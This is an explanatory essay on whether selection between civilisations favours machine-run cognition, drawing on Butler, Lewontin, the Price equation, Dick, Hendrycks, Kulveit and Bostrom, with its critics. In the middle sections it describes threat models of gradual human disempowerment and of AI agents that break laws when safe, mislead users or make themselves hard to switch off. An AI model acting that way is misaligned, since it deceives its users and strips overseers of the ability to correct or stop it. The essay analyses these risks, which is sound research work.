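# Could Selection Between Civilisations Lead to Machine-Based Cognition?

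## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Several writers on evolution, technology and the long-term future have proposed that civilisations compete much as organisms do, and that those which hand their thinking to machines will displace those which keep people in charge. The proposal extends Darwin's theory of natural selection from living things to whole societies. Traits that help organisms leave more offspring become more common. If some civilisations grow and last better than others, the traits that help them do so should spread in the same way, whether or not anyone would have chosen the result.

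In this debate, a civilisation is a large society with its own institutions, technology and stock of knowledge. It may be one of several on Earth, or one spread around a star. Machine-based cognition means perception, memory, reasoning and decision-making carried out mainly by artificial systems rather than human brains.

1. Civilisations differ in how they process information: in who or what gathers facts, remembers them, reasons about them and decides.
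2. Civilisations pass these differences on, both to later generations of their own members and to the colonies and successor states that they found.
3. Some of these differences make a civilisation grow, survive or spread more than others do.
4. Machine-based cognition is a difference of this kind, and it works in a civilisation's favour.
5. Machine-based cognition will therefore come to prevail, unless something stops the contest.

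The conclusion does not imply that people would lose control. A society could let machines do nearly all of its reasoning while people kept the power to overturn the results. Such a civilisation is human-centred, because people still make the main decisions or can reverse them, however many machines they use. In a machine-run civilisation, artificial systems make the main decisions and people cannot in practice overturn them. If both kinds use the same machines equally well, machine-based cognition could prevail everywhere while people remained in charge. An argument that people would lose control therefore needs a stronger fourth premise, namely that a civilisation gains by giving up the human veto and not merely by using machines.

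The last step could also fail. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi lists three things that could stop competition from settling the outcome: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or technology that lets each power defend itself with few resources and ignore its rivals.

### Samuel Butler's letter of 1863

The idea appeared in print less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, under the name "Cellarius". The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), described machinery as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever, and suggested that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. Butler gave the example of the pocket watch, which he said had developed from the bulky clocks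 of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

Butler concluded that machines would become supreme because people were giving them more power every day, along with a capacity for self-regulation that would serve machines as intellect had served the human race. Butler thought this outcome was "simply a question of time". Butler also concluded that machines would treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would need people to build, feed and repair them.

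The second conclusion is weaker than the first. It assumes that machines would treat people kindly because they depend on them, and they depend on people only because they can't reproduce without human help. Butler conceded that machines might gain the ability to reproduce on their own, since people had an interest in giving it to them, and noted that machines were already helping to make other machines. Even while machines do depend on people, that is a poor guarantee of kindness, since people depend on sheep and still eat them. Butler answered this comparison by pointing out that machines would want people's services rather than their flesh.

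The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately. Butler added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he later imagined a country that had destroyed most of its mechanical inventions.

In Butler's letter, machines compete with one another for human customers, and humankind as a whole gives way to them. Rivalry between civilisations is the modern addition. Butler never quite explains why people who saw the danger would not act on it, and this rivalry supplies a reason. A united humankind could smash its machines if it wished, but a country that did so next to a rival that kept its own would be taking a much greater risk.

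### Lewontin's conditions

Premises 1 to 3 are a version of the standard recipe for natural selection, which comes from the American geneticist Richard Lewontin. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals in a population vary in form, physiology and behaviour; different variants survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations. These are usually shortened to variation, differences in survival or reproduction, and inheritance. The population evolves while all three hold.

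The recipe appeals to people who write about civilisations for two reasons. It does not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so customs that children learn from their elders qualify as well as genes. It also does not require a struggle over scarce resources. Lewontin gives the example of two bacterial strains in a broth with more food than either can use. If one strain divides faster, it will make up a growing share of the total. Similarly, a machine-run civilisation could become predominant without attacking anyone if it grew faster than the others for long enough.

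Lewontin pointed out that the logic of natural selection still holds if one replaces "individual" with "population", "species" or even "community". But he found almost no direct evidence, from experiments or from nature, for many of biologists' claims about selection on units other than the individual. The lack of observations to match the theory has been a problem for the subject ever since.

The recipe also has exceptions, some of which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith collected in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). One, from Robert Brandon, concerns a trait such as wealth. Richer individuals have more offspring, and the offspring resemble their parents but tend to be somewhat poorer. In a worked example with twelve individuals, the two tendencies cancel exactly, and the next generation looks just like the last. Similarly, societies that give more decisions to machines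 might grow faster, while each new generation of their citizens took some of those decisions back. If the two effects cancelled, the world's average reliance on machines would stay the same even though all three conditions held.

Godfrey-Smith also considers pure culling, in which individuals of one type die more often than those of another and none reproduce. He regards this as only part of natural selection, but he draws no sharp line between culling and the full process, so a process can be more or less Darwinian. The case matters because civilisations seldom have anything like offspring and mostly expand, contract, merge and collapse.

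Knowing that civilisations satisfy the three conditions may not tell us much. The political theorist Samuel Bagg (2017), in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, thinks it quite likely that Darwinian principles apply to human societies at some level of abstraction, but denies that social scientists should therefore change how they work. Biologists learn from asking what a trait is good for because they already know a good deal about the pressures on animals, which must find food, avoid predators and attract mates. Without comparable knowledge of what makes societies proliferate, social scientists would learn little from the same question. The case for machine-based cognition therefore depends on premise 4. Showing that such cognition is an advantage requires evidence about societies and machines, which the logic of selection cannot supply.

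### Three kinds of competitor

Since the recipe works for any unit, anyone who uses it in an argument has to specify the unit. The biologist Andy Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, lists four things that every claim about selection involves: the units that undergo selection, their arena or population, the character that changes, and the target, meaning the measure of success that counts as fitness. Writers on machines and selection have had at least three units in mind.

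In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies Lewontin's conditions to AI systems themselves. Assadi writes mainly about societies on Earth, though his scenarios extend to digital minds and settlers in space. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of science Steven Dick (2003) considers civilisations around different stars.

| Competitor | Arena | How traits pass on | What counts as success |
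|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Markets, armed forces and the computers they own | Copying and modifying earlier systems, or imitating them | More copies, or a larger share of computing power |
| Societies on Earth | One planet, with frequent contact | Upbringing, schooling, institutions, imitation of neighbours | Population, territory, wealth, survival |
| Civilisations around different stars | A galaxy | Continuity at home and the founding of colonies | Star systems settled, length of survival |

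Evidence about one row does not apply to another without further argument. Selection on a small unit can oppose selection on the larger unit that contains it. Lewontin describes a gene in mice that spreads because males with one copy pass it to more than half of their sperm. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, and a small population in which every mouse has two copies can die out. An AI system might likewise spread through a country's ministries because it impressed the officials who chose it, yet leave the country weaker than its neighbours.

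The mechanisms differ too. Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, modelled programs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris proved that average fitness in such a model need not rise over time and can fall towards zero. It climbs to the highest reachable level if one assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself. These results are useful for thinking about AI systems but have no obvious bearing on states, because nobody allots territory to states the way people allot computing power to programs.

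Dick's case differs more basically because none of his premises involves competition between civilisations. His three premises are that the oldest civilisations could be billions of years old, that technological civilisations last more than a century and probably far longer, and that cultural change in the long run overtakes biological change and produces something beyond biological intelligence. The galaxy could fill with machine intelligence if every civilisation changed in the same direction on its own and never met another. Dick could therefore be right about the outcome without his argument supporting the idea that selection produces it.

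### The Price equation

Telling selection apart from other kinds of change takes some bookkeeping, and the standard tool is a formula that George Price published in 1970. Price was an American chemist and science journalist who had turned to evolutionary theory in London. For the average value of a trait in a population, the formula is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

The symbols have these meanings when the members of the population are societies and the trait is reliance on machines:

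- z is the share of one society's decisions that machines make, from 0 to 1.
- z̄ is the average of z over all societies, with larger societies weighing more, and Δz̄ is the change in that average between two dates.
- w is a society's fitness: its size at the later date divided by its size at the earlier one. A society that doubles has w = 2, and one that vanishes has w = 0.
- w̄ is the average of w.
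- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when societies with a high machine share tend to grow more.
- Δz, without the bar, is the change in machine share inside a single society.
- E means the average over all societies, weighted by their size at the earlier date.

The first term on the right is the part of the change due to selection. The second is the part due to change within the members, which Gardner calls transmission.

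Suppose four societies of equal size have machine shares of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, for an average of 0.4. The last two then double in size, while each society's machine share stays the same. The four values of w are 1, 1, 2 and 2, so w̄ is 1.5. The average of w times z is 0.7, and subtracting 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 leaves a covariance of 0.1. Dividing this by w̄ gives a first term of about 0.067. The second term is zero because no society changed internally, so the average rises from 0.4 to 0.467 entirely through selection.

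Suppose the same four societies start again, but this time none of them grows and the first two copy the others. Every w is 1, so fitness does not vary and the covariance is zero. The first two societies each gain 0.4 and the others gain nothing, so the average gain is 0.2. This raises the mean to 0.6 without any selection.

Growth and copying can also happen together, and they need not pull the same way:

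| What happens | Selection | Change within societies | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.6 societies double; nobody copies | +0.067 | 0 | 0.467 |
| Nobody grows; the 0.2 societies copy | 0 | +0.200 | 0.600 |
| The 0.6 societies double; the 0.2 societies copy | +0.067 | +0.133 | 0.600 |
| The 0.2 societies double and also copy | −0.067 | +0.267 | 0.600 |

In the last row, societies that began with fewer machines grew faster, so selection works against machines, but the machine share still rises to 0.6.

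The equation is an identity, true whatever happens because it follows from the definitions of its terms. Some critics have compared it to the footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner accepts the comparison but thinks it does no harm. Gardner's reason is that someone who does not know the game needs to be told how a team wins, and the equation similarly defines selection in general, whereas particular models give only instances of it. But the equation only divides up a change that has already happened. It cannot predict whether societies with more machines will grow faster next time, so premise 4 does not follow from it.

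Looking only at averages can also miss selection. If three societies of equal size have machine shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the middle one doubles in size, the covariance is zero and the average stays at 0.4, even though selection is favouring a particular mixture of people and machines.

### Replacement and conversion

A trait can take over in two ways, and the first two rows of the table show each in its pure form. In replacement, a trait spreads because those who have it grow or survive while those who lack it die or shrink, if only as a share of the whole. In conversion, it spreads because those who lacked it adopt it and survive. Historical cases usually involve both. Assadi writes that when farmers with larger populations encroached on the land of hunter-gatherers, the hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming. Farmers replaced those who died out or lost their land,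 while those who took up farming were converts.

The difference matters greatly to the people involved, and it also matters for the evidence. A steady trend towards machine decision-making would not show that selection was at work. The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle (2020) illustrates this in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* by simulating twenty generations of a thousand singers, with each generation learning its songs from the one before. In the first version, simpler songs attract more learners. In the second, learners pick their teachers at random but slightly simplify what they hear. In the third, complicated songs attract more learners, but the learners simplify so heavily that songs still become simpler. The three trends look almost the same, though selection drives the first, is absent from the second and opposes the third.

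Conversion also removes the variation that replacement needs. Gardner shows that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait, which is how much fitness changes with the trait. Once the two low-share societies have copied the others, all four stand at 0.6, the variance is zero, and selection on this trait stops, however large the advantage of machines may be. Replacement is also limited. If the high-share societies in the first row kept doubling while the others did not grow, the average would rise from 0.467 to 0.52 and then 0.556, but it would never pass 0.6, because selection cannot favour a higher share until some society tries one.

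Competition can drive change even when the selection term is zero, because the equation tracks what happened to each society, not why. Foragers who took up farming because they feared being replaced, as their neighbours were, count as converts. Likewise, if every government handed decisions to machines out of fear of its rivals, the whole change would count as conversion.

The division also depends on how fitness is defined. Nettle, whose subject is culture, measures the fitness of singers by how many people learn from them. Counting the four societies this way reverses the result in the second row of the table. Each high-share society now has two "descendants", itself and the society that copied it, and each low-share society has none. The values of w become 0, 0, 2 and 2, the covariance is 0.2, and the whole rise from 0.4 to 0.6 counts as selection. Both methods are valid, but Nettle's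 measures the success of a practice rather than the success of the societies that follow it. The claim that some civilisations will displace others is about the success of societies, so w has to measure a society's own growth or survival, and a society that changes its ways and survives has not been displaced.

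## The case that competition favours machine-run civilisations

### Dick's Intelligence Principle

People who expect machines to prevail usually start from the premise that intelligence helps with almost everything a society does. Dick generalised this into the Intelligence Principle: "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." He regards the growth of knowledge and intelligence as the main force behind cultural change.

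Dick points out that individuals, groups and societies seek better education, information and technology because these give them an advantage. He also thinks that intelligence has decided contests between species, since larger brains enabled *Homo sapiens* to outcompete the other hominids. The capacity of the human brain has not changed for about 100,000 years, and its structure limits what genetic engineering could add, so Dick expects artificial intelligence to matter more than any other technology. He writes that a society that could increase its intelligence would do so, or would put itself in danger by failing to.

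The mention of peril adds competition to an argument that doesn't otherwise depend on it. A society might improve its machines out of curiosity or for convenience, but one that declined to would have to live alongside others that had improved theirs.

Dick admits that there is no widely accepted theory of how cultures evolve, and that he is extrapolating from current trends. He also considers the objection that people may refuse the change to machine-based cognition on moral grounds. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama, for example, has called for regulation of biotechnology to protect human nature. Dick replies that such resistance may lose its effect over longer periods. This reply is partly convincing, since a ban would have to hold for thousands of years in every society able to break it. But a society that broke the ban could also restore it, so a single lapse would end the ban for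 good only if the change were irreversible.

Dick reaches his conclusion about other stars by applying the principle over very long times. He counts a civilisation's age from its first electronic computers. It is biological for the first century, people and machines merge over the next nine centuries, and after that it is "postbiological", meaning that artificial intelligence has replaced biological intelligence. He estimates that intelligence could have appeared in our galaxy four or five billion years ago. If civilisations last a billion years and stay biological for at most the first thousand, only one in a million is biological at any given time. The figure depends heavily on the lifespan. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years on average, the same reasoning would make one in ten biological, and Dick accepts that if they die out within a few centuries of inventing computers, the universe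 is not postbiological. Writers on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of other civilisations, still discuss the idea, as in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026).

The argument so far does not show that a society must lose control of its very intelligent machines. For that claim, Dick quotes Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway, who wrote in 1966 that any society that develops highly intelligent automata must resign itself to being controlled by them. They thought a society could avoid this only by keeping the machines well below their makers in intellect and destroying them or clearing their memories at regular intervals. A society that did this would stay in charge but lose most of the machines' usefulness, and a rival that skipped the precautions would have better machines.

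### The three conditions applied to civilisations

Dick describes a direction of change without a detailed mechanism. Hendrycks proposes natural selection as the mechanism, and argues that it works on anything that meets Lewontin's conditions. One of his examples is the web browser. Early browsers such as Mosaic could show only simple pages. Developers built each new version on the last, and users moved to the browsers that served them best. Internet Explorer lost its users after it gained a reputation for being slow and insecure, and Microsoft turned to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. Hendrycks thinks that inheritance only requires each version to resemble the one before, so browsers can meet this condition without having offspring. In the same way, modern chemistry descends from alchemy, though chemists kept only part of what the alchemists taught.

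Hendrycks also argues that AI systems meet the conditions. Different users will want different systems, developers will reuse earlier code, data and designs, and some systems will spread more than others. A civilisation is much larger and messier than a browser, but one can find a counterpart for each condition.

Civilisations vary in how they handle information. The Inca kept accounts on knotted cords, while Chinese dynasties relied on written records and examined candidates for office. Some modern states have planned production centrally, and others have left it to markets. States today differ in how much computing power they have and which decisions they automate.

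There is some evidence that such differences affect growth. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) analysed a databank on hundreds of past societies, from villages to empires. On average, these societies first grew in population and territory, then improved their writing, texts and money, and then grew again. Shin and colleagues suggest that a society needs a certain capacity to process information before it can grow past a certain size. The middle step was nearly universal in the Old World regions they studied, though not in the Americas. Their result supports the idea that information processing helps civilisations expand, but it is little evidence of whether it helps them displace others, because the study traces how societies developed rather than which ones replaced others. It also concerns tools that made human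 officials more effective but left the decisions to them.

Civilisations pass on institutions, laws and archives, which outlast the people who run them. A civilisation that relies on machines also passes on code and trained models, which its successors can copy exactly. Human skill is much harder to pass on, since every new official needs about twenty years of upbringing and schooling.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) takes up the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why no outstanding company has cloned itself until its descendants filled every market. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, whom nobody can copy, so a company often can't even preserve its own culture as it ages. A company staffed entirely by AI systems could copy its best manager, its best team or the whole organisation. Patel is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes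 how such companies would work. If he is right, something similar should hold for governments. A government that ran on software could reproduce itself in a new colony far more faithfully than any past empire has. Machines would then help a civilisation win and also make the contest between civilisations more Darwinian than it has ever been.

Reproduction is the loosest part of the comparison, and critics concentrate on it. Defenders of the comparison can count as reproduction anything that brings more people, territory or resources under a civilisation's institutions, including growth at home and conquest. Founding a colony is closer to having offspring, and so is secession. The American states, for example, left the British Empire but kept English common law. According to the review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Turchin and Gavrilets, who use mathematical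 models to study history, treat warfare as the force that produced hierarchical societies and very large empires.

### From routine tasks to strategic decisions

Even if civilisations do meet the three conditions, machine-run ones will spread only if it pays to give machines authority. Hendrycks argues that it would pay, and describes how competition could lead firms and governments to do it in small steps:

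1. A firm uses AI systems for jobs such as writing emails, placing advertisements and producing software, and its staff check the results carefully.
2. Months or years pass without a correction, so managers drop the checks to save time and money.
3. Managers replace detailed instructions with open-ended ones. Where they used to describe each advertisement, they now ask for a new campaign based on past successes.
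4. Open-ended work needs wider powers, so the firm gives its AI systems access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and authority to hire and dismiss people.
5. AI systems make the strategic decisions that chief executives and politicians make now.

Firms and countries that resist handing more over to AI systems fall behind those that continue. Nobody has to want the final result, because each step brings a modest saving. Hendrycks also expects the steps to become harder to reverse once AI systems run power grids, financial systems and parts of people's personal lives.

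Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe the same pressure on companies and states. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they can't compete at all. They expect states that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to lose power to states that rely on machines. Firms and individuals may also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which would leave fewer capable people to fall back on.

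Kulveit and colleagues add a reason why the ordinary check on bad government might fail. Governments have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so they have had practical reasons to educate them and give them some say. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. If machines did most of the work, every state would be in a similar position. In the past, a country that treated its people well often gained a productive workforce and a motivated army. A human-centred civilisation could no longer count on that advantage over its rivals.

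These arguments mostly show that machines are useful. The stronger claim, that a civilisation gains by giving up the human veto, rests largely on speed. Hendrycks writes that computer processors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so a machine that thought a million times faster than a person could do the equivalent of 11 days of human thinking each second. By the same arithmetic, an official who spent an hour reviewing a decision would delay the machine by the equivalent of 114 years.

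The handicap is smaller than that figure implies. Building a power station or moving an army takes long enough to leave time for review, however fast the planner thinks, and people would need to review only the main decisions. The veto puts a civilisation at the greatest disadvantage when both sides must act within seconds, as in missile defence.

War also gives governments a reason to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Hendrycks imagines a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it gives its AI systems more autonomy, and a 100% chance of losing the war if it holds back while its enemy does not. If autonomy would prevent defeat as long as the government kept control, the government would take the risk unless it thought losing control was more than ten times as bad as losing the war. If both governments took the risk and the risks were independent, the chance that at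 least one of them lost control would be 19%.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. This assumption matters most for the later steps in Hendrycks's sequence. If AI systems stopped improving once they could handle routine work, firms would still have reason to stop checking that work, but no reason to let machines set strategy.

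### Whether the machines that prevail would be selfish

Hendrycks also claims that the AI systems which spread most will be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. He compares it to male lions killing cubs fathered by other males, which they often do because the mother will then mate again sooner. The lions bear the cubs no malice, but those that do this leave more descendants.

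To see how this could apply to machines, suppose two firms use similar AI agents. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is safe and profitable. Hendrycks concludes that less constrained agents will generally do better and that other firms will adopt them. He expects the same of agents that mislead their users or make themselves hard to switch off.

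Animals sometimes help each other, so Hendrycks asks whether the same mechanisms would lead AI systems to help people. He thinks most of these mechanisms would not. Animals that return favours need partners with something to offer, and people would have little to offer machines far more capable than themselves. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would be much more closely related to one another than to us. Cooperative groups can defeat less cooperative ones, but a group of AI systems would gain nothing by including people who slowed it down.

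Kaj Sotala (2012) draws an analogy from biochemistry in *Technology will destroy human nature*. When Sol Spiegelman let a virus's RNA copy itself in a test tube, the RNA lost most of its length over many rounds, because shorter molecules copied faster and no longer needed the genes for infecting a cell. Sotala suggests that AI systems that didn't have to respect human life and property might likewise outcompete those that did.

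The comparison assumes that restraint is only a disadvantage. Among people, someone known for never cheating gets offers that a known cheat does not, and courts can make cheating unprofitable. Hendrycks himself sees promise in incentives, artificial consciences and institutions that punish bad behaviour, though he expects competition to weaken them.

A civilisation could become machine-run even if its AI systems were not selfish. A ministry's AI systems might follow every instruction faithfully, and the country could still become machine-run because its officials no longer understood enough to give different instructions. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence even if no AI system tries to seize power. Making AI systems honest and obedient would guard against the outcome Hendrycks fears most, but it might speed up delegation, because people hand more work to assistants they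 trust.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) considers what competition might do to minds. He describes two futures in which intelligence becomes ever more capable while everything that people value disappears. He does not predict either future, but uses them to undermine the belief that evolution, having produced us, will go on producing good things.

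Both scenarios involve mind uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. In the first, "the Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to split uploaded minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload no longer needs to know arithmetic, because it can rent a module whenever it has accounts to do. It can also hire modules to put its thoughts into words and eventually to run its personal life. Uploads that keep these abilities may enjoy using them, as some people enjoy growing their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and lose out over time to uploads that outsource.

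At the end of this process, there may be no complete minds left. The economy could be rich and technologically advanced without containing anyone who was conscious or whose welfare mattered. Bostrom fears this outcome because nobody would be there to benefit. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons.

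The scenario could fail if the most efficient arrangement of modules is a bundle much like a human mind. For example, a mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both might need a matching executive module. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no good reason to count on it, because human minds may be the best design only within the limits of human neurons.

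In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious but have little to live for. People enjoy humour, love, games and art because the dispositions behind them helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. Those dispositions may not help in a future economy, where the fittest worker might be one that does repetitive work without a break. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes a method that would suit such an economy, in which an employer could save a digital worker's state at its most productive moment and start a fresh copy from it whenever a short task came up.

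Bostrom thinks that we have been spared this kind of pressure because human desires are poorly adapted to modern conditions. People who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs, but few people do. Economies have therefore grown faster than populations, and average incomes have risen. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their population might double within days. Even if they colonised space in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow far more slowly than their population. Unless something limited copying, average income would fall towards subsistence, leaving nothing for hobbies.

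Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that play and art would survive as displays of quality, the way the peacock's tail has. Advanced beings could hire auditors to inspect one another's abilities directly, which would take fewer resources. And not every display that takes effort or risk is worth having, since gang violence can be one too.

The scenarios concern individual minds, but Bostrom connects them to competition between powers. A state could protect its hobbyists by taxing outsourcing and subsidising complete minds. This would lower its productivity, and rival powers that cared only about productivity would outgrow it. Selection would then act among states, even though the state had suppressed it among its own citizens. A state that foresaw this might drop the protection before any rival overtook it. Assadi calls a future that competition shapes against almost everyone's wishes an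 "evolutionary future". Bostrom thinks only a single power at the highest level, which he calls a singleton, could prevent one.

### Dying out and shrinking as a share

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which machine-run civilisations could outcompete human-centred ones. Human-centred civilisations might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps with as many people as before, while their share of the world's population and wealth kept falling. Bostrom doubts that they could defend their property forever against more efficient neighbours. He would regard even a peaceful decline in share as a disaster, because the resources that others took could have supported more worthwhile lives.

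Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction within a single society. People might remain rich while machines made more and more of the decisions, or they might struggle to afford land, energy and food because machines could use the same resources more profitably. Their example of the milder outcome is Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the surrounding states.

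Simple arithmetic shows how quickly a share can change. Suppose that human-centred civilisations grow at a rate g, with continuous compounding, and machine-run ones at the faster rate g + s. After t years, the ratio of machine-run output to human-centred output, which is the machine-run side's odds, has multiplied by:

e^(st)

The common rate g cancels out, so only the gap s matters. A rise from a 1% share to a 50% share takes the odds from 1 to 99 to even, a 99-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the change takes about 4.6/s years.

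| Annual growth gap (s) | From 1% to 50% | From 1% to 99% | From one in a million to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 920 years | 1,840 years | 2,760 years |
| 2% | 230 years | 460 years | 690 years |
| 20% | 23 years | 46 years | 69 years |

How long a group keeps its growth advantage matters much more than how small it starts. Given the same advantage, a group that begins with a millionth of the world's output needs only three times as long to reach half of it as one that begins with a hundredth.

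Slower-growing civilisations can also prosper while their share of total output shrinks. If human-centred civilisations grew at 1% a year and machine-run ones at 3%, the human-centred share would fall from 99% to 1% in 460 years, while human-centred output would grow about a hundredfold. People in the human-centred civilisations could be far richer than their ancestors and still have almost no influence on the rest of the world.

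These gaps are large by historical standards. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. That is about 2.3% a year, so a 2% gap would nearly equal a typical country's whole growth rate, and it would have to last for more than two centuries. A 20% gap would require growth that no country has sustained. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reserves "explosive" for world growth above 30% a year.

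However, large shifts in countries' shares of world output have happened before. Forethought estimates that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States from about 25% to about 70%. Multiplying the odds gives a similar result: a 25% share is odds of 1 to 3, which become 8 to 3, or 73%. The gap between countries might also widen over time. If a country could use its output to build more machine workers, which then produced more output, a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one.

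Forethought's main doubt is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. The essay tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a determined effort to stop the technology from spreading. Without that effort, the gap might close within a few years. A 20% gap lasting five years would raise a 1% share to only about 2.7%.

Copying matters even more for the question of who makes the decisions. A human-centred civilisation can copy its rivals' machines, but not their lack of a human veto. Once the machines have spread, the two kinds of civilisation differ only in how much the veto slows growth. If machines added 20 percentage points to annual growth and the veto subtracted 0.5, human-centred civilisations that copied the machines would take 920 years to fall from 99% of the world's output to half, compared with 23 years if they hadn't copied them.

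## The case that civilisations do not evolve as organisms do

Companies and empires can compete without evolving as finches do. Critics of the argument from selection accept that some civilisations outlast others, but doubt that competition between civilisations has the features that let natural selection produce eyes and wings. They therefore doubt that biologists' conclusions about organisms apply to civilisations.

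### Darwinian by degrees

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop this objection in *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks. They accept that many kinds of competition meet Lewontin's conditions, but they regard those conditions as a bare minimum. They prefer a framework from Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), which places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions are features that populations have to varying degrees. Populations that have most of these features to a high degree are paradigm cases of natural selection. The rest are marginal, and biology is a poorer guide to how they will change.

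One dimension is the fidelity of copying. An improvement helps later generations only if they inherit it, though some errors are necessary because perfect copying would produce nothing new. Cells with nuclei make at most about one error per ten billion base pairs when they copy DNA. Successor states copy their parents much more loosely, keeping some laws and offices and discarding others. Loose copying can favour a moderately fit type whose variants also do fairly well over a very fit type whose variants mostly fail. Harris describes this effect, which biologists call the "survival of the flattest". By the same logic, institutions that still work when copied badly would spread further than finely tuned ones.

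Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that companies do not evolve complex adaptations. Such adaptations build up only if faithful inheritance and steady selection continue through many generations. Companies compete hard, but they seldom produce new companies that closely resemble them.

Clear reproduction is another dimension, and the one on which Boudry and Friederich class empires and human societies as marginal. Societies grow at different rates because some are fitter than others, but no definite event counts as giving birth. This matters because reproduction multiplies the chances of further improvement. A bacterium with a useful mutation can leave millions of descendants, and any of them might acquire the next one. An empire that doubles in size does not multiply its chances in this way, because it is still one empire.

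Traits can also pass between contemporaries, which is called horizontal transmission. If offspring inherit only from their parents, lines of descent form a branching tree. Horizontal transmission links the branches, as when bacteria exchange genes or companies borrow from competitors. A lineage can't displace its rivals with an invention they already have, and Boudry and Friederich argue that selection weakens as horizontal transmission increases.

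Boudry and Friederich give most weight to foresight. An aircraft designer knows enough physics to predict what a change will do, and can replace a whole design instead of altering it slightly and waiting to see which aircraft crash. Foresight can guide both how variants are produced and which ones are selected. Boudry and Friederich think selection matters more, because a breeder who chooses which variants reproduce controls the direction of change even if the variants arise at random.

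Success must also depend on the competitors' own characteristics. A society might flourish because it sits on coal or has weak neighbours, and its institutions would then spread even though they hadn't contributed to its success.

Machines would move civilisations in both directions at once:

| Dimension | Animals | Past societies | Machine-run civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of copying | Very high | Low | Very high for software |
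| Clear reproduction | Birth | Rare and hard to define | Possible, by copying a whole administration |
| Copying from contemporaries | Rare | Common | Easy, unless owners keep software secret |
| Foresight | None | Some | Probably much more |

The factors in the top two rows would make civilisations more Darwinian, as Patel's picture of firms that clone themselves suggests, while those in the bottom two would make them less so. Exact copying helps a civilisation's rivals as well as its colonies, because a program works as well for rivals who steal or buy it as for its makers.

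### Gabora's objection

The psychologist Liane Gabora (2011), in *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution*, rejects natural selection altogether as an explanation of cultural change. She accepts, however, that culture adapts and shows some of the same patterns as living things, such as random drift.

Darwin had to explain how species change even though organisms don't pass on traits they acquire during life. A rat that loses its tail, for example, does not have tailless young. He proposed that differences present from birth become more common if they help organisms reproduce. Gabora attributes the failure to inherit acquired traits to the two ways organisms use their genetic code. They read it to build a body, and they copy it without reading it to make eggs and sperm. Injuries and learning change the body but generally don't change the copied code.

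Culture has no such barrier, because people who hear an idea can rework it and pass on the reworked version. Gabora argues that acquired changes can accumulate orders of magnitude faster than inherited ones, and so swamp the effect of selection wherever they persist. In her view, culture doesn't need Darwin's solution because the problem he was solving doesn't arise there.

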